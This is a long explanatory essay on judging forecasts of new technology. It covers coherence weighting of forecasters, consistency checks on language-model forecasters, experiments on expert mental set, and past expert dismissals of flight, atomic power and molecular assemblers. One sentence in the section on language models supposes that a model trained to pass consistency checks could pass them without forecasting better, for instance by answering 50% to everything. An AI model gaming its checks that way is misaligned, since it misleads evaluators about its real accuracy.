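Several teams have found that weighting people by their coherence improves a pooled forecast. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* reports gains on real forecasts about sports and the economy. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the pooled forecasts significantly more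 accurate than making the estimates coherent without weights. But all the estimates concerned the 2008 US presidential election, so a single surprise could affect thousands of them, and the data set provides far fewer independent tests than its size suggests.

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) reports that repairing incoherent forecasts and weighting forecasters by coherence together improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average. Fan and colleagues (2019) also found gains on general-knowledge and forecasting questions when they weighted people by their rank in coherence.

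To find out why, Collins and colleagues repaired everyone's answers before pooling them, so that any further gain had to come from the weights. They simulated groups of up to 100 people by drawing repeatedly from the original participants. In the students' general-knowledge experiment, weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4%. The other data came from 2,858 people who answered questions about two turtle species that carry certain genes at different rates on a fictional island. Participants received some of the probabilities and had to work out the rest, which could be derived with Bayes' theorem. Here weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%.

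Collins and colleagues think coherence helps for different reasons in the two tasks. In the turtle problem, the calculation that makes the answers coherent also makes them correct. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's 2018 study of intelligence analysts used a task of this type. Coherentisation made the analysts' answers more accurate, but this is weak evidence about forecasts of real events, because those forecasters aren't given the right numbers to start from.

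In the general-knowledge task, coherence is a sign of knowing the answer. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon gives a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "one or the other", and is coherent without trying. A student who is guessing has to remember earlier guesses to stay coherent. This was much harder when the related statements were spread out among other topics, and weighting by coherence also worked better then.

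If this explanation is right, coherence on one topic should be a poor guide to knowledge of another. Collins and colleagues tested this by weighting each student's answer on a topic by that student's coherence on the other 59. The weighting produced almost no improvement when related statements appeared together, and a small and inconsistent improvement when they were spread out. In the turtle problem, where the same skill applies throughout, coherence on one set of questions was a better guide to accuracy on another. Coherent forecasts about fusion are therefore little evidence that an expert is reliable about brain emulation, unless both forecasts depend on the same kind of calculation.

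Coherence weighting sometimes makes a forecast worse. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 0.5 to every question, which was coherent but gave them an average error of about 0.25. Simulated groups of 100 were more likely to include one of them than groups of 25, and under the most severe weighting the larger groups were less accurate in one version of the task. Karvetski and colleagues had a partial remedy for people who write 0.5 when they mean "no idea". Suppose such a person gives a probability of 0.5 that Armstrong was first on the moon, 0.5 that Aldrin was, and 0.5 that it was one or the other. The first two answers add up to 1 instead of 0.5, so the person receives less weight. This kind of check doesn't detect someone who is certain that Aldrin was first, because the answers 0, 1 and 1 are coherent.

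The 21.4% gain also depends on measuring accuracy by absolute error. Anyone who thinks a statement is more likely true than false can expect the lowest error by claiming certainty, and severe weighting tended to select people who were coherent and certain. Collins and colleagues chose absolute error because plain averaging can't reduce it on true-or-false questions, which isolates the effect of the weights. But a proper scoring rule would penalise confident mistakes more heavily, so the gain might be smaller.

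### Consistency checks for language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions separately, without the model remembering its earlier answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues did this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) with models of that year, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their ten checks include comparing forecasts for an event and its negation, comparing forecasts for two wordings of the same question, and testing the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities.

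Their main measure imagines a market maker who uses the model's probabilities as opening prices and adjusts them as a bettor trades. The size of a violation is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. If a model gives p to an event and q to its negation, that profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, and the researchers counted anything from there upwards as a violation. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by the same ten points but give about 0.057, since ten points matter more near 0 or 1. By this standard o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, contradicted itself on 58% of the pairs made from questions on two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold.

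Paleka and colleagues then compared violations with accuracy on 242 questions from those sites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all resolved by late August 2024. A positive correlation in this table means that models with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
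| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation is the highest of forty (ten checks, two measures of violation and two sets of questions), and the researchers had few models to compare. Better models are also likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that the models' error rates on a general exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, and the ten checks together correlated only slightly more strongly. The negation check is the easiest to run, but on the news questions the models that violated it more tended to have better Brier scores.

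They also tried to repair incoherent forecasts. A program prompted GPT-4o-mini for forecasts on a question and some logically related ones, found the consistent probabilities that would earn the bettor the most against the originals, and returned the new probability for the first question. The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions, because the accuracy test covered only the original question. A model trained to pass such checks might also learn to pass them without forecasting any better, since answering 50% to everything passes several of them.

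The models in this study are now two years old, and Paleka and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for later models. The stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected for their 2026 paper still contain contradictions.

### Forecasts of distant technology

In all of these studies, the answers were already known or arrived within months. The reasons coherence weighting works suggest it would be less useful for a technology decades away. It can pick out the students who know who first walked on the moon, but nobody knows when the first brain emulation will run. It could still help with mistakes in combining probabilities. A neuroscientist who correctly multiplies the chances of three steps will do better than one who forgets to, provided the three estimates are reasonable.

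Coherence doesn't show whether a forecaster's assumptions are right. If an enthusiast for a new type of magnet wrongly assumes that it will make fusion cheap, their forecasts could be coherent but less accurate than those of a careless sceptic whose slip makes their forecasts incoherent.

| Probability of a commercial fusion plant | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 40% | 70% | 80% |
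| Sceptic | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Sceptic after repair | 7.5% | 7.5% | 10% |

The enthusiast is perfectly coherent because all three answers rest on the same assumption. If the magnet fails and no plant opens by 2055, the enthusiast's Brier scores will add up to 1.29, compared with 0.023 for the sceptic, or 0.021 after the repair. Coherence weighting would still have favoured the enthusiast. If the magnet works, the enthusiast may be the better forecaster. We can't use the theorem to decide which of them to believe, because once the sceptic's forecasts are coherent, neither set scores better in every outcome.

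Weighting experts by coherence might even favour the less accurate ones. In Tetlock's scenario exercise, the foxes' probabilities became more incoherent than the hedgehogs', so weighting by coherence afterwards would have given more influence to the hedgehogs, who were the worse forecasters in the rest of his research. I expect the same problem in a workshop on human-level AI, where someone with one firm theory can answer every question from it without contradicting themselves.

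Coherentisation has a related weakness. The least-squares method is easiest to justify if people hold coherent probabilities and report them with random errors, but some contradictions have a different cause. Grace and colleagues suspected that some AI researchers had misread the question and divided 100% among three deadlines. A researcher who answered 40%, 30% and 30% in that way meant that the technology had a 40% chance of arriving by the first date, 70% by the second and 100% by the third. The nearest coherent set is 33% for all three, which lowers the one correct figure and leaves the other two far from what the researcher meant. Asking the researcher what they meant would fix the error that an automatic repair would hide.

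Better evidence on longer forecasts should arrive soon. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve no later than 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Once the questions resolve, researchers can test whether the models that contradicted themselves least in 2024 were also the most accurate about events up to four years away.

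## Does training in a field narrow how an expert reasons about a new kind of case?

An expert's forecasts can be perfectly coherent and still wrong, like those of the enthusiast whose fusion forecasts all rested on one mistaken assumption about magnets. Training could lead to such an assumption. An engineer who has spent twenty years on one type of reactor may judge a new type by the problems of the old one. Psychologists have tested whether knowledge narrows thinking in this way, mainly with puzzles and chess problems. Other researchers have studied how scientists score unfamiliar ideas.

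### How practice can get in the way

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reviews several theories of how people become skilled. Though they differ in detail, in all of them practice leaves a person with a stock of remembered situations, each linked to a response that worked. In one theory, recall of past solutions runs alongside the slower process of working the problem out, and recall produces an answer first more often as the stock grows. A familiar feature of a new problem then brings the old response to mind quickly and without effort. Since that response is usually good enough, people have little reason to look for another.

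Mental set, also called the Einstellung effect, is the tendency to apply a familiar method or assumption to a problem that it does not fit. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. Suppose you have jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and you need 100 litres. You fill the largest jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-litre jug once and the 3-litre jug twice. After five puzzles of this kind, people got one like it in which the jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and you need 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3.

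More than 80% of Luchins's participants missed the shorter method. He then gave them a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the five introductory puzzles.

Cognitive entrenchment lasts longer than a mental set, which can form in one sitting. Dane's *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010) defines entrenchment as "a high level of stability in one's domain schemas", where a schema is an organised body of knowledge about how things in a field work. The paper, which is theoretical, proposes that entrenchment depends on a person's working environment and focus of attention as well as on expertise, so an expert could avoid it.

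### Baseball fans and word puzzles

Luchins's participants had practised on only five puzzles. In *Expertise as mental set*, Wiley (1998) tested knowledge that people had built up over years. She adapted a task in which people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". A baseball fan may think of "home plate" and then "broken home", and get stuck because "home" doesn't go with "shot". People who knew more about baseball did worse on puzzles designed to mislead them in this way. A good working memory usually helps with these puzzles, but it didn't help people who knew a lot about baseball on the misleading ones. *When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) reports that working with a partner could help.

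Bilalić and colleagues object that baseball fans are experts on baseball, not on word puzzles, and that Wiley chose the words to trap them. They make a similar objection to an experiment in which Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge. Deep changes hurt experts' play more than novices', but the altered game was a new one, and the experts still played it better than the novices. Another often-cited result may be wrong. In 1995 Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container. When other researchers repeated the study two years later with better controls, people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

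The objection matters less for forecasts of new technology, because experts who make them are also working outside the task they trained for. A neuroscientist who studies memory in mice has no practice at predicting whether anyone will emulate a human brain. Like a bridge player under new rules, she has knowledge that still helps but may also mislead her.

### Chess players who miss a shorter win

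To test experts within their own field, Bilalić and colleagues asked 34 strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position that had two. One was a five-move "smothered mate", where a player sacrifices the queen so that one of the opponent's own pieces blocks the king's escape. Every serious player learns this trick when young. The other win took only three moves but was less familiar. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

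| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the three-move win when the familiar one was there | Found it when the familiar one was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| 6 international masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A players | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| 8 class B players | 1 | not tested | 13% |
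| 8 class C players | 0 | not tested | 0% |

The masters and candidate masters had the skill to find the shorter win, since they all found it once the bishop had moved and the familiar win, a smothered mate, was gone. When the familiar win was available, they did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. Players that much weaker would have almost no chance against them in an ordinary game. Differences in effort don't explain the failures either. Everyone saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, and those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically under ten seconds.

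Twelve other experts who saw both solutions predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. The true figures were 18% and 0%. Experts who know the answer seem to underestimate how easily a colleague could miss it.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked the eyes of candidate masters working on this position. The players said they were looking for a shorter win, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate. Bilalić and colleagues explain in a later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, that an idea that has come to mind directs attention to whatever fits it, so the person sees mostly supporting evidence and the idea looks even better. The effect also persisted after a bishop was moved to rule out the familiar solution. Players who had first seen the position with two wins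 then took 78 seconds to find the three-move win, while players of similar strength who saw only the second version took 37.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect. They tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. Experts can abandon a familiar idea if it fails visibly and soon, but a forecast for 2060 that rests on the wrong idea won't fail visibly for decades.

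### Do the strongest players escape?

All six grandmasters found the shorter win, and across the whole group of strong players, the more skilled were more likely to find it. This contradicts any simple claim that experts become more rigid as they learn more. But the sample was small, and the curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the results gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding the win, so six out of six probably overstates how reliably grandmasters would do so. In a second experiment with four problems of a more ordinary kind, 92% of the answers from grandmasters and international masters were the best move, against 69% for masters and 35% for candidate masters.

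The likely reason, as Bilalić and colleagues suggest, is that the best players have met the rarer pattern often enough for it to come to mind in the few seconds they spend looking. If so, the result is only mildly reassuring about forecasts of new technology. Nobody has seen a working brain emulation, so even the most experienced specialists have no memory of one to draw on.

A third experiment came closer to that situation. Twelve players, all specialists in the same line of play, saw three positions. In the first, a well-known plan worked. In the second, one piece stood on a different square and the plan failed, as they all knew. In the third, that piece was still on the bad square, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan in the third position, and none of the seven other players did. Most of the players thought of it and rejected it. The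 successful grandmasters were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back and examined the plan properly.

This may be the best laboratory model of how specialists judge new technology. The players had learned a correct reason why an approach fails, and kept applying it after something else had removed the obstacle. Some historical dismissals of new technology may have gone wrong in the same way. The grandmasters' success shows that deep knowledge can also help experts overcome this error, although they had years of quick feedback on the game they were judging.

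### One fire, two predictions

Experts can also go wrong because they use different parts of their knowledge in different situations. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, ran two experiments in which experts predicted the spread of bush fires, whose physics is complex but well understood. Fires tend to spread with the wind and uphill, so a light downhill wind and the slope push a fire in opposite directions. The experts were usually accurate but sometimes made large errors, and they gave contradictory predictions for the same fire when the context changed. They expected it to spread with the wind if crews had to bring it under control, but uphill against the wind if it was a back burn, which firefighters light to remove fuel from the main fire's path.

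The context made no physical difference. A plausible explanation is that firefighters usually light back burns in light winds, when the slope matters more, and fight their worst fires in strong winds. Each rule works in the conditions where they learned it. The experts knew both rules but didn't combine them when a case required both.

Something similar might contribute to the gap between when AI researchers expect machines to be able to do every task and when they expect them to be able to do every occupation. The word "task" may make researchers think of benchmarks, where progress has been fast, while "occupation" may make them think of workplaces, where change is slow, but no one has tested this explanation.

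### How scientists score unfamiliar ideas

Scientists who review grant proposals do something closer to forecasting, because they judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) turned a real grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Some of the researchers worked in that field and others didn't. They gave 2,130 scores in total, each from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants didn't know one another's names.

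Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research. They measured closeness by the overlap between the keywords of a proposal and those of the reviewer's publications. Scores were about one point higher in the most distant pairings than in the closest, and the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Ranking the proposals by the scores of their closest experts moved each one by 32 places on average, so the choice of reviewers matters a good deal.

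Experts were assigned to proposals at random, so the closeness of a proposal to an expert's own field must have caused the stricter scores. Those scores may still be accurate. Boudreau and colleagues think the closest experts noticed more faults, and nobody knows how good the proposals were.

The result on novelty is more directly relevant to forecasts but much less certain. Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as novel if its keywords included many pairs that had never appeared together in a database of 21 million medical articles. They estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text. The lower scores were mainly in the most novel fifth, while a little novelty seemed to raise scores.

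Without the adjustments, the penalty for novelty was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. The adjusted estimate rests on 689 scores of roughly 50 proposals, which is few for so many adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel projects may really have worse prospects. If training in a field made people hostile to new ideas in it, the closest experts should have penalised novelty most. They found no sign of that, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

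Journals seem to favour novel research. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that are rarely cited together. Journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. The corresponding gap for conventionality was larger, at 19.9 points. A manuscript can be both novel and conventional if most of its references are standard and a few are surprising.

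Much of the preference for novel work came from editors, who sent the most novel manuscripts out for review 5.6 points more often than the least novel. Across all the journals with data, the specialist reviewers' recommendations had no strong relation to novelty, although reviewers for the physics journals somewhat favoured it. Specialists therefore didn't block novel work at the reviewer stage. However, Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports that novel manuscripts take longer to get through review.

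The two studies measured novelty differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The stage of the work probably matters too, because a finished paper contains results that can persuade a sceptic, which a proposal lacks. In the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), Teplitskiy cautions that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage at earlier stages. A proposal for a technology that doesn't exist yet is at the earliest stage, so the grant experiment is the better comparison despite its weaknesses.

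### Why knowledge is still worth having

The stored patterns that misled the chess masters usually help them. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* reports an experiment by Neil Charness and colleagues in which expert players looked at the important pieces more than intermediate players did, even in the first five places their eyes settled. In Sheridan and Reingold's study, some novices but no experts chose familiar moves that were blunders. Most new ideas fail, and someone has to recognise the bad ones. An outsider is free of the specialist's habits but lacks the knowledge to see that an attractive idea breaks a physical law or repeats an old failure.

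Peer reviewers also have a mixed record. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals and judged that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. But the journals rejected the 14 articles in the sample that were later cited most.

In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki suggested there are two kinds of expertise. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when conditions change. Inagaki later found a simple example of this adaptability in young children who had kept goldfish. They used what they had learned to make sensible predictions about a frog, an animal they had never looked after.

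The distinction between routine and adaptive experts gives a reason to ask a specialist in a new technology why her usual rule holds and what would have to change for it to fail. A specialist who can answer is better placed to notice when the rule no longer applies. But adaptive experts are hard to identify in advance if the evidence of adaptability is success on a new problem. Experience doesn't distinguish them from routine experts, who also have years of it.

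Asking people from outside the field may not avoid the problem. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, a 2016 psychology paper, describes insiders as more prone to inflexibility but notes that both insiders and outsiders can produce creative ideas, and that the role of distance from a field remains unclear.

### From chess problems to forecasts

Applying these experiments to forecasts of unprecedented technology is an inference. The puzzles and chess problems take minutes, and reviewing a paper takes weeks or months. The chess researchers knew that a better move existed, and players found it when one bishop was moved, so the researchers could show that the players had been stuck. Nobody knows the right answer about brain emulation, so if a neuroscientist says that the old obstacles still apply, an observer can't tell whether she has a mental set or is correct.

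A forecaster also has far longer to think than the ten seconds or so most chess players took before giving up, and has colleagues who disagree with her. These advantages should help, but they may not be enough. Bilalić and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that political experts kept their theories and discounted the evidence when events proved their predictions wrong. They suggest that the biased attention they recorded in chess players may also explain such cases, but present this as a hypothesis for future work.

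The survey of neuroscientists does little to answer this question. It found no sign that specialists as a group leaned one way, but training could still have narrowed individual specialists' reasoning in opposite directions.

Even if training does narrow an expert's view, her forecast could end up either too high or too low. The players who settled for the smothered mate relied too much on a familiar idea, while those who rejected the plan in the third experiment gave up on a familiar idea too soon. A fusion engineer could likewise be too hopeful because she overrates the design she works on, or too pessimistic because its problems are the only ones she thinks of. An economist who assumes that advanced AI will affect wages as earlier machines did could also be wrong in either direction. The possibility that an expert has a mental set is a reason to be less certain of her forecast, but not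 a reason to raise or lower it.

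## When experts call a technology impossible, what have they shown?

A fusion engineer who calls a new kind of reactor impossible may have found a fatal flaw, or she may be judging it by the problems of the old kind. She could mean by "impossible" that a law of nature forbids the goal, that nobody knows how to reach it, or that this particular design would fail. Only a law of nature rules out the goal, because someone may later discover a method or design a reactor without the flaw.

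A perpetual-motion machine is impossible in the strong sense, because it would have to create energy. Reviving a brain preserved with aldehyde is impossible at present, because nobody knows how to undo the chemical fixation. Sometimes an expert has shown only that one design fails. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell published a calculation that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), puts the true figure at very roughly one ton per pound. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he assumed that the rocket would accelerate so slowly that it burned most of its fuel fighting Earth's gravity.

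An expert who appeals to a law also has to show that the law covers every way of reaching the goal. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape from Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. Both figures are about right and energy is conserved, but as Clarke points out, the fuel doesn't have to escape. In 1959 a Soviet rocket burned hundreds of tons of fuel close to Earth to send half a ton to the Moon.

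### Nerve and imagination

Clarke, who wrote both science and science fiction, sorted such mistakes into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the expert handles the known facts correctly but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example of the second is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within decades, astronomers were using the spectroscope to determine it from starlight.

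In a failure of nerve, the expert says that no method is known when one is already in print, and a colleague could correct him by pointing to it. In a failure of imagination, the expert concludes that because no method is known, none will ever be found. Comte would have been right if he had said only that nobody in 1835 knew how to analyse a star. However, Clarke sorted his cases into the two classes after the outcome was known, and an expert's contemporaries often can't tell whether a vital fact is missing.

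### Newcomb and the flying machine

Simon Newcomb was one of the most eminent American astronomers of his time. On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the magazine *The Independent* published his pessimistic article on flying machines. He had made much of the same case in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), and he combined the two in a chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

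Newcomb's notorious claim about flight applied only to known methods. He considered it proved that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" would carry people long distances through the air. He knew how a wing works, and explained that a flat plate, tilted slightly upwards and driven forward fast enough, will support any weight. His doubts were about machines of steel, cloth and wire driven by steam or electricity. He allowed that the twentieth century might discover natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird.

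His main argument was about size. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight goes up eight times but the area of its wings only four times. Suppose the small machine weighs m and carries a load b, so that its wings support m + b. At the same speed the larger wings support 4(m + b). The larger machine weighs 8m, which leaves a load of

4(m + b) − 8m = 4(b − m).

Newcomb argued that if a flying machine could carry a load no heavier than itself, a machine twice the size would carry nothing. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

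The law is correct, and Newcomb himself said that it applies only to copies of a single model. But the calculation also assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so if the larger machine flies 41% faster, its wings support 8(m + b) and it carries eight times the load. This takes about eleven times the power, and Newcomb reckoned that an engine enlarged in the same way would give less than eight times. So size alone could not show whether a larger machine would fly, because the answer also depended on how much power a light engine could produce. Newcomb considered steam and electric power, but the Wrights used a petrol engine.

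Two other steps in Newcomb's argument also failed. In 1901 he called for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. That sheet would provide 400 square metres of wing, but the Wrights flew with about 47, made of cloth on a wooden frame braced with wires. Newcomb also thought that a pilot who slowed down to land would plummet. Yet people had been landing gliders for years, and the engineer Octave Chanute, in *Chanute Experiments*, described how the operator of a full-sized glider shifted his weight as he came down.

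Clarke calls this a failure of nerve, because the means of flight were already available and Newcomb had tried to use the facts of aerodynamics without understanding the subject. Newcomb's lack of understanding weakens the case as evidence about experts. He was an expert on the motions of the Moon and planets, while the specialists on flight were people like Chanute, who thought the problem worth working on. According to Clarke, when Newcomb heard of the Wrights' success, he said that an aeroplane could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot. The Wrights took up a passenger in 1908.

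### Rutherford and the chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, was judging his own field when he warned against hoping for power from splitting it. He gave the warning on 11 September 1933, at the end of a talk to the British Association in Leicester reviewing a quarter of a century's work on the subject. Reports differ on how much he ruled out. According to *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History, he said that anyone who expected a source of power "from transformation of these atoms" was talking moonshine. Nature (1933) applied the word to hopes of power from atomic transmutations in general. A wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), went further and said experiments had proved that the hopes were moonshine.

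If Rutherford meant the reactions he had just described, he was right. Two of his colleagues, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, were splitting lithium atoms by firing protons at them with energies of up to 0.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Each split released about 17 MeV, so at least one proton in 25 had to cause a split to recover the energy put into the beam. Fewer than one in a million did, because nearly all the protons lost their energy to the atoms' electrons. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares the method to making antimatter in an accelerator as fuel for an engine.

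Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London that year, read the report in *The Times* the next day. He thought about it as he walked, and an answer came to him as he waited to cross a street. (He told the story twice, with slightly different details, as the BBC's *A Point of View* notes.) UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* gives it in his words: he needed an element "which is split by neutrons and which would emit two neutrons" for each one absorbed. A neutron has no electric charge, so it slips past the electrons and the nucleus doesn't repel it. If every split releases two neutrons, and each causes another split, then the eightieth round alone splits

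2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

nuclei, as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. One neutron is enough to start the process, so the cost of the beam no longer matters.

Rutherford also knew about the neutron, and in the same address he called it a powerful tool for future research. He wrongly assumed, as was natural for anyone who worked with beams, that each reaction would need its own particle from outside. Szilard didn't know of an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and in the following years he tried several wrong ones. Physicists had a candidate only after the discovery in Germany in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium. They achieved the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

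Clarke treats Rutherford as the great failure of imagination, and notes that he often made fun of people who predicted atomic power. The historian John Jenkin disagrees, arguing that Rutherford took the possibility seriously in private and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it. In either case, "no known method" was true in 1933, and Szilard would have had to accept it. Unlike Rutherford, he worked out what a method would need and then looked for it.

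Experts can also dismiss an idea in strong words while giving it a moderate probability. When Enrico Fermi, who later led the team that built the first reactor, heard Szilard's idea, he replied "Nuts!" The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%.

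### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The dispute over molecular assemblers is harder to judge, because nobody has yet proved either side right. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines a few hundred atoms across that would build objects by guiding individual chemical reactions. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, was inspired by the book but came to think that the machines couldn't exist. His article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) gives "never" as the answer to how soon we would see them.

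He imagined an assembler placing up to a billion atoms a second. At that rate one machine would need about 19 million years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon, so assemblers would be useful only in enormous numbers, and they would have to copy themselves. In the extracts that Hal Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, Smalley makes two objections to assemblers. The first is the "fat fingers" problem. Atoms near a reaction all affect one another's bonds, so the machine would need a finger to control each atom in the area. That area is only about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, and the fingers are themselves made of atoms, so there isn't room for them all. The second is the "sticky fingers" problem. An atom will bond to the finger that holds it, and often can't be released in the right place.

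Drexler answered that nobody had proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the four letters of their debate. Drexler's machines would hold reactive molecules, not separate atoms, and press them together in a chosen position. Bonds already hold the atoms within each molecule, so those atoms need no fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who worked on the same ideas, add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that ordinary chemistry could first make parts of 10 to 100 atoms, which a machine could assemble with far more room to work.

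Smalley welcomed Drexler's agreement that fingers were impossible and changed his objection. He argued that if the machine uses something like an enzyme, it needs water, and chemistry in water can't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. If it doesn't use water, he asked what new chemistry it would use. According to KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), Drexler later replied that many enzymes work in other liquids. This corrects a detail of Smalley's argument but does little to answer his objection, since no enzyme makes steel in any liquid.

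### A chemist and a designer of machines

By the last two letters they were no longer discussing the same question. Smalley was concerned with what happens when two molecules meet. A rigid arm controls six quantities, three for the position of the molecule it holds and three for its orientation. But describing the positions of twenty reacting atoms takes sixty numbers, and all sixty must change together in a particular way to give the right product. Pushing molecules together will make them react, he wrote, but usually in the wrong way. Chemists learn this from years of reactions that give the wrong product.

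In Drexler's "nanofactory", conveyors would bring in the parts, computers would control their positions, and spare components would take over from faulty ones. It would contain no enzymes and no roaming, self-copying robots. If two molecules gave the wrong product, the designer would choose other molecules or a different position, and could build something useful even if most reactions didn't work, as long as enough of them did.

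Smalley's reply to this was his best argument. He had seen no convincing reason to think that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but very short. Reliability matters because the errors accumulate. If each step fails with probability ε, the chance of making N steps without an error is

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ e^(−εN),

so a part that takes a million steps comes out perfect only 37% of the time even if one step in a million fails. Redundancy can rescue a machine with a few bad parts, but not one whose basic reactions fail one time in a hundred. How many suitable reactions exist, and how often they go wrong, are questions for experiments, and neither man had the results.

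Drexler calls his approach exploratory engineering. Ordinary engineers design things that can be built now, while exploratory engineers work out what known physical laws would allow with tools that don't exist yet. They make cautious assumptions and leave wide safety margins, so that the result is a lower limit on what future technology could do. Early rocketry theorists worked this way, and Drexler compared his studies to the work on space flight before Sputnik. The method can refute a claim that something is physically impossible, but it doesn't give a date or show how to build the first machine. Wide margins protect a design only against problems the designer has thought of, and Smalley argued that Drexler had overlooked most of the chemistry.

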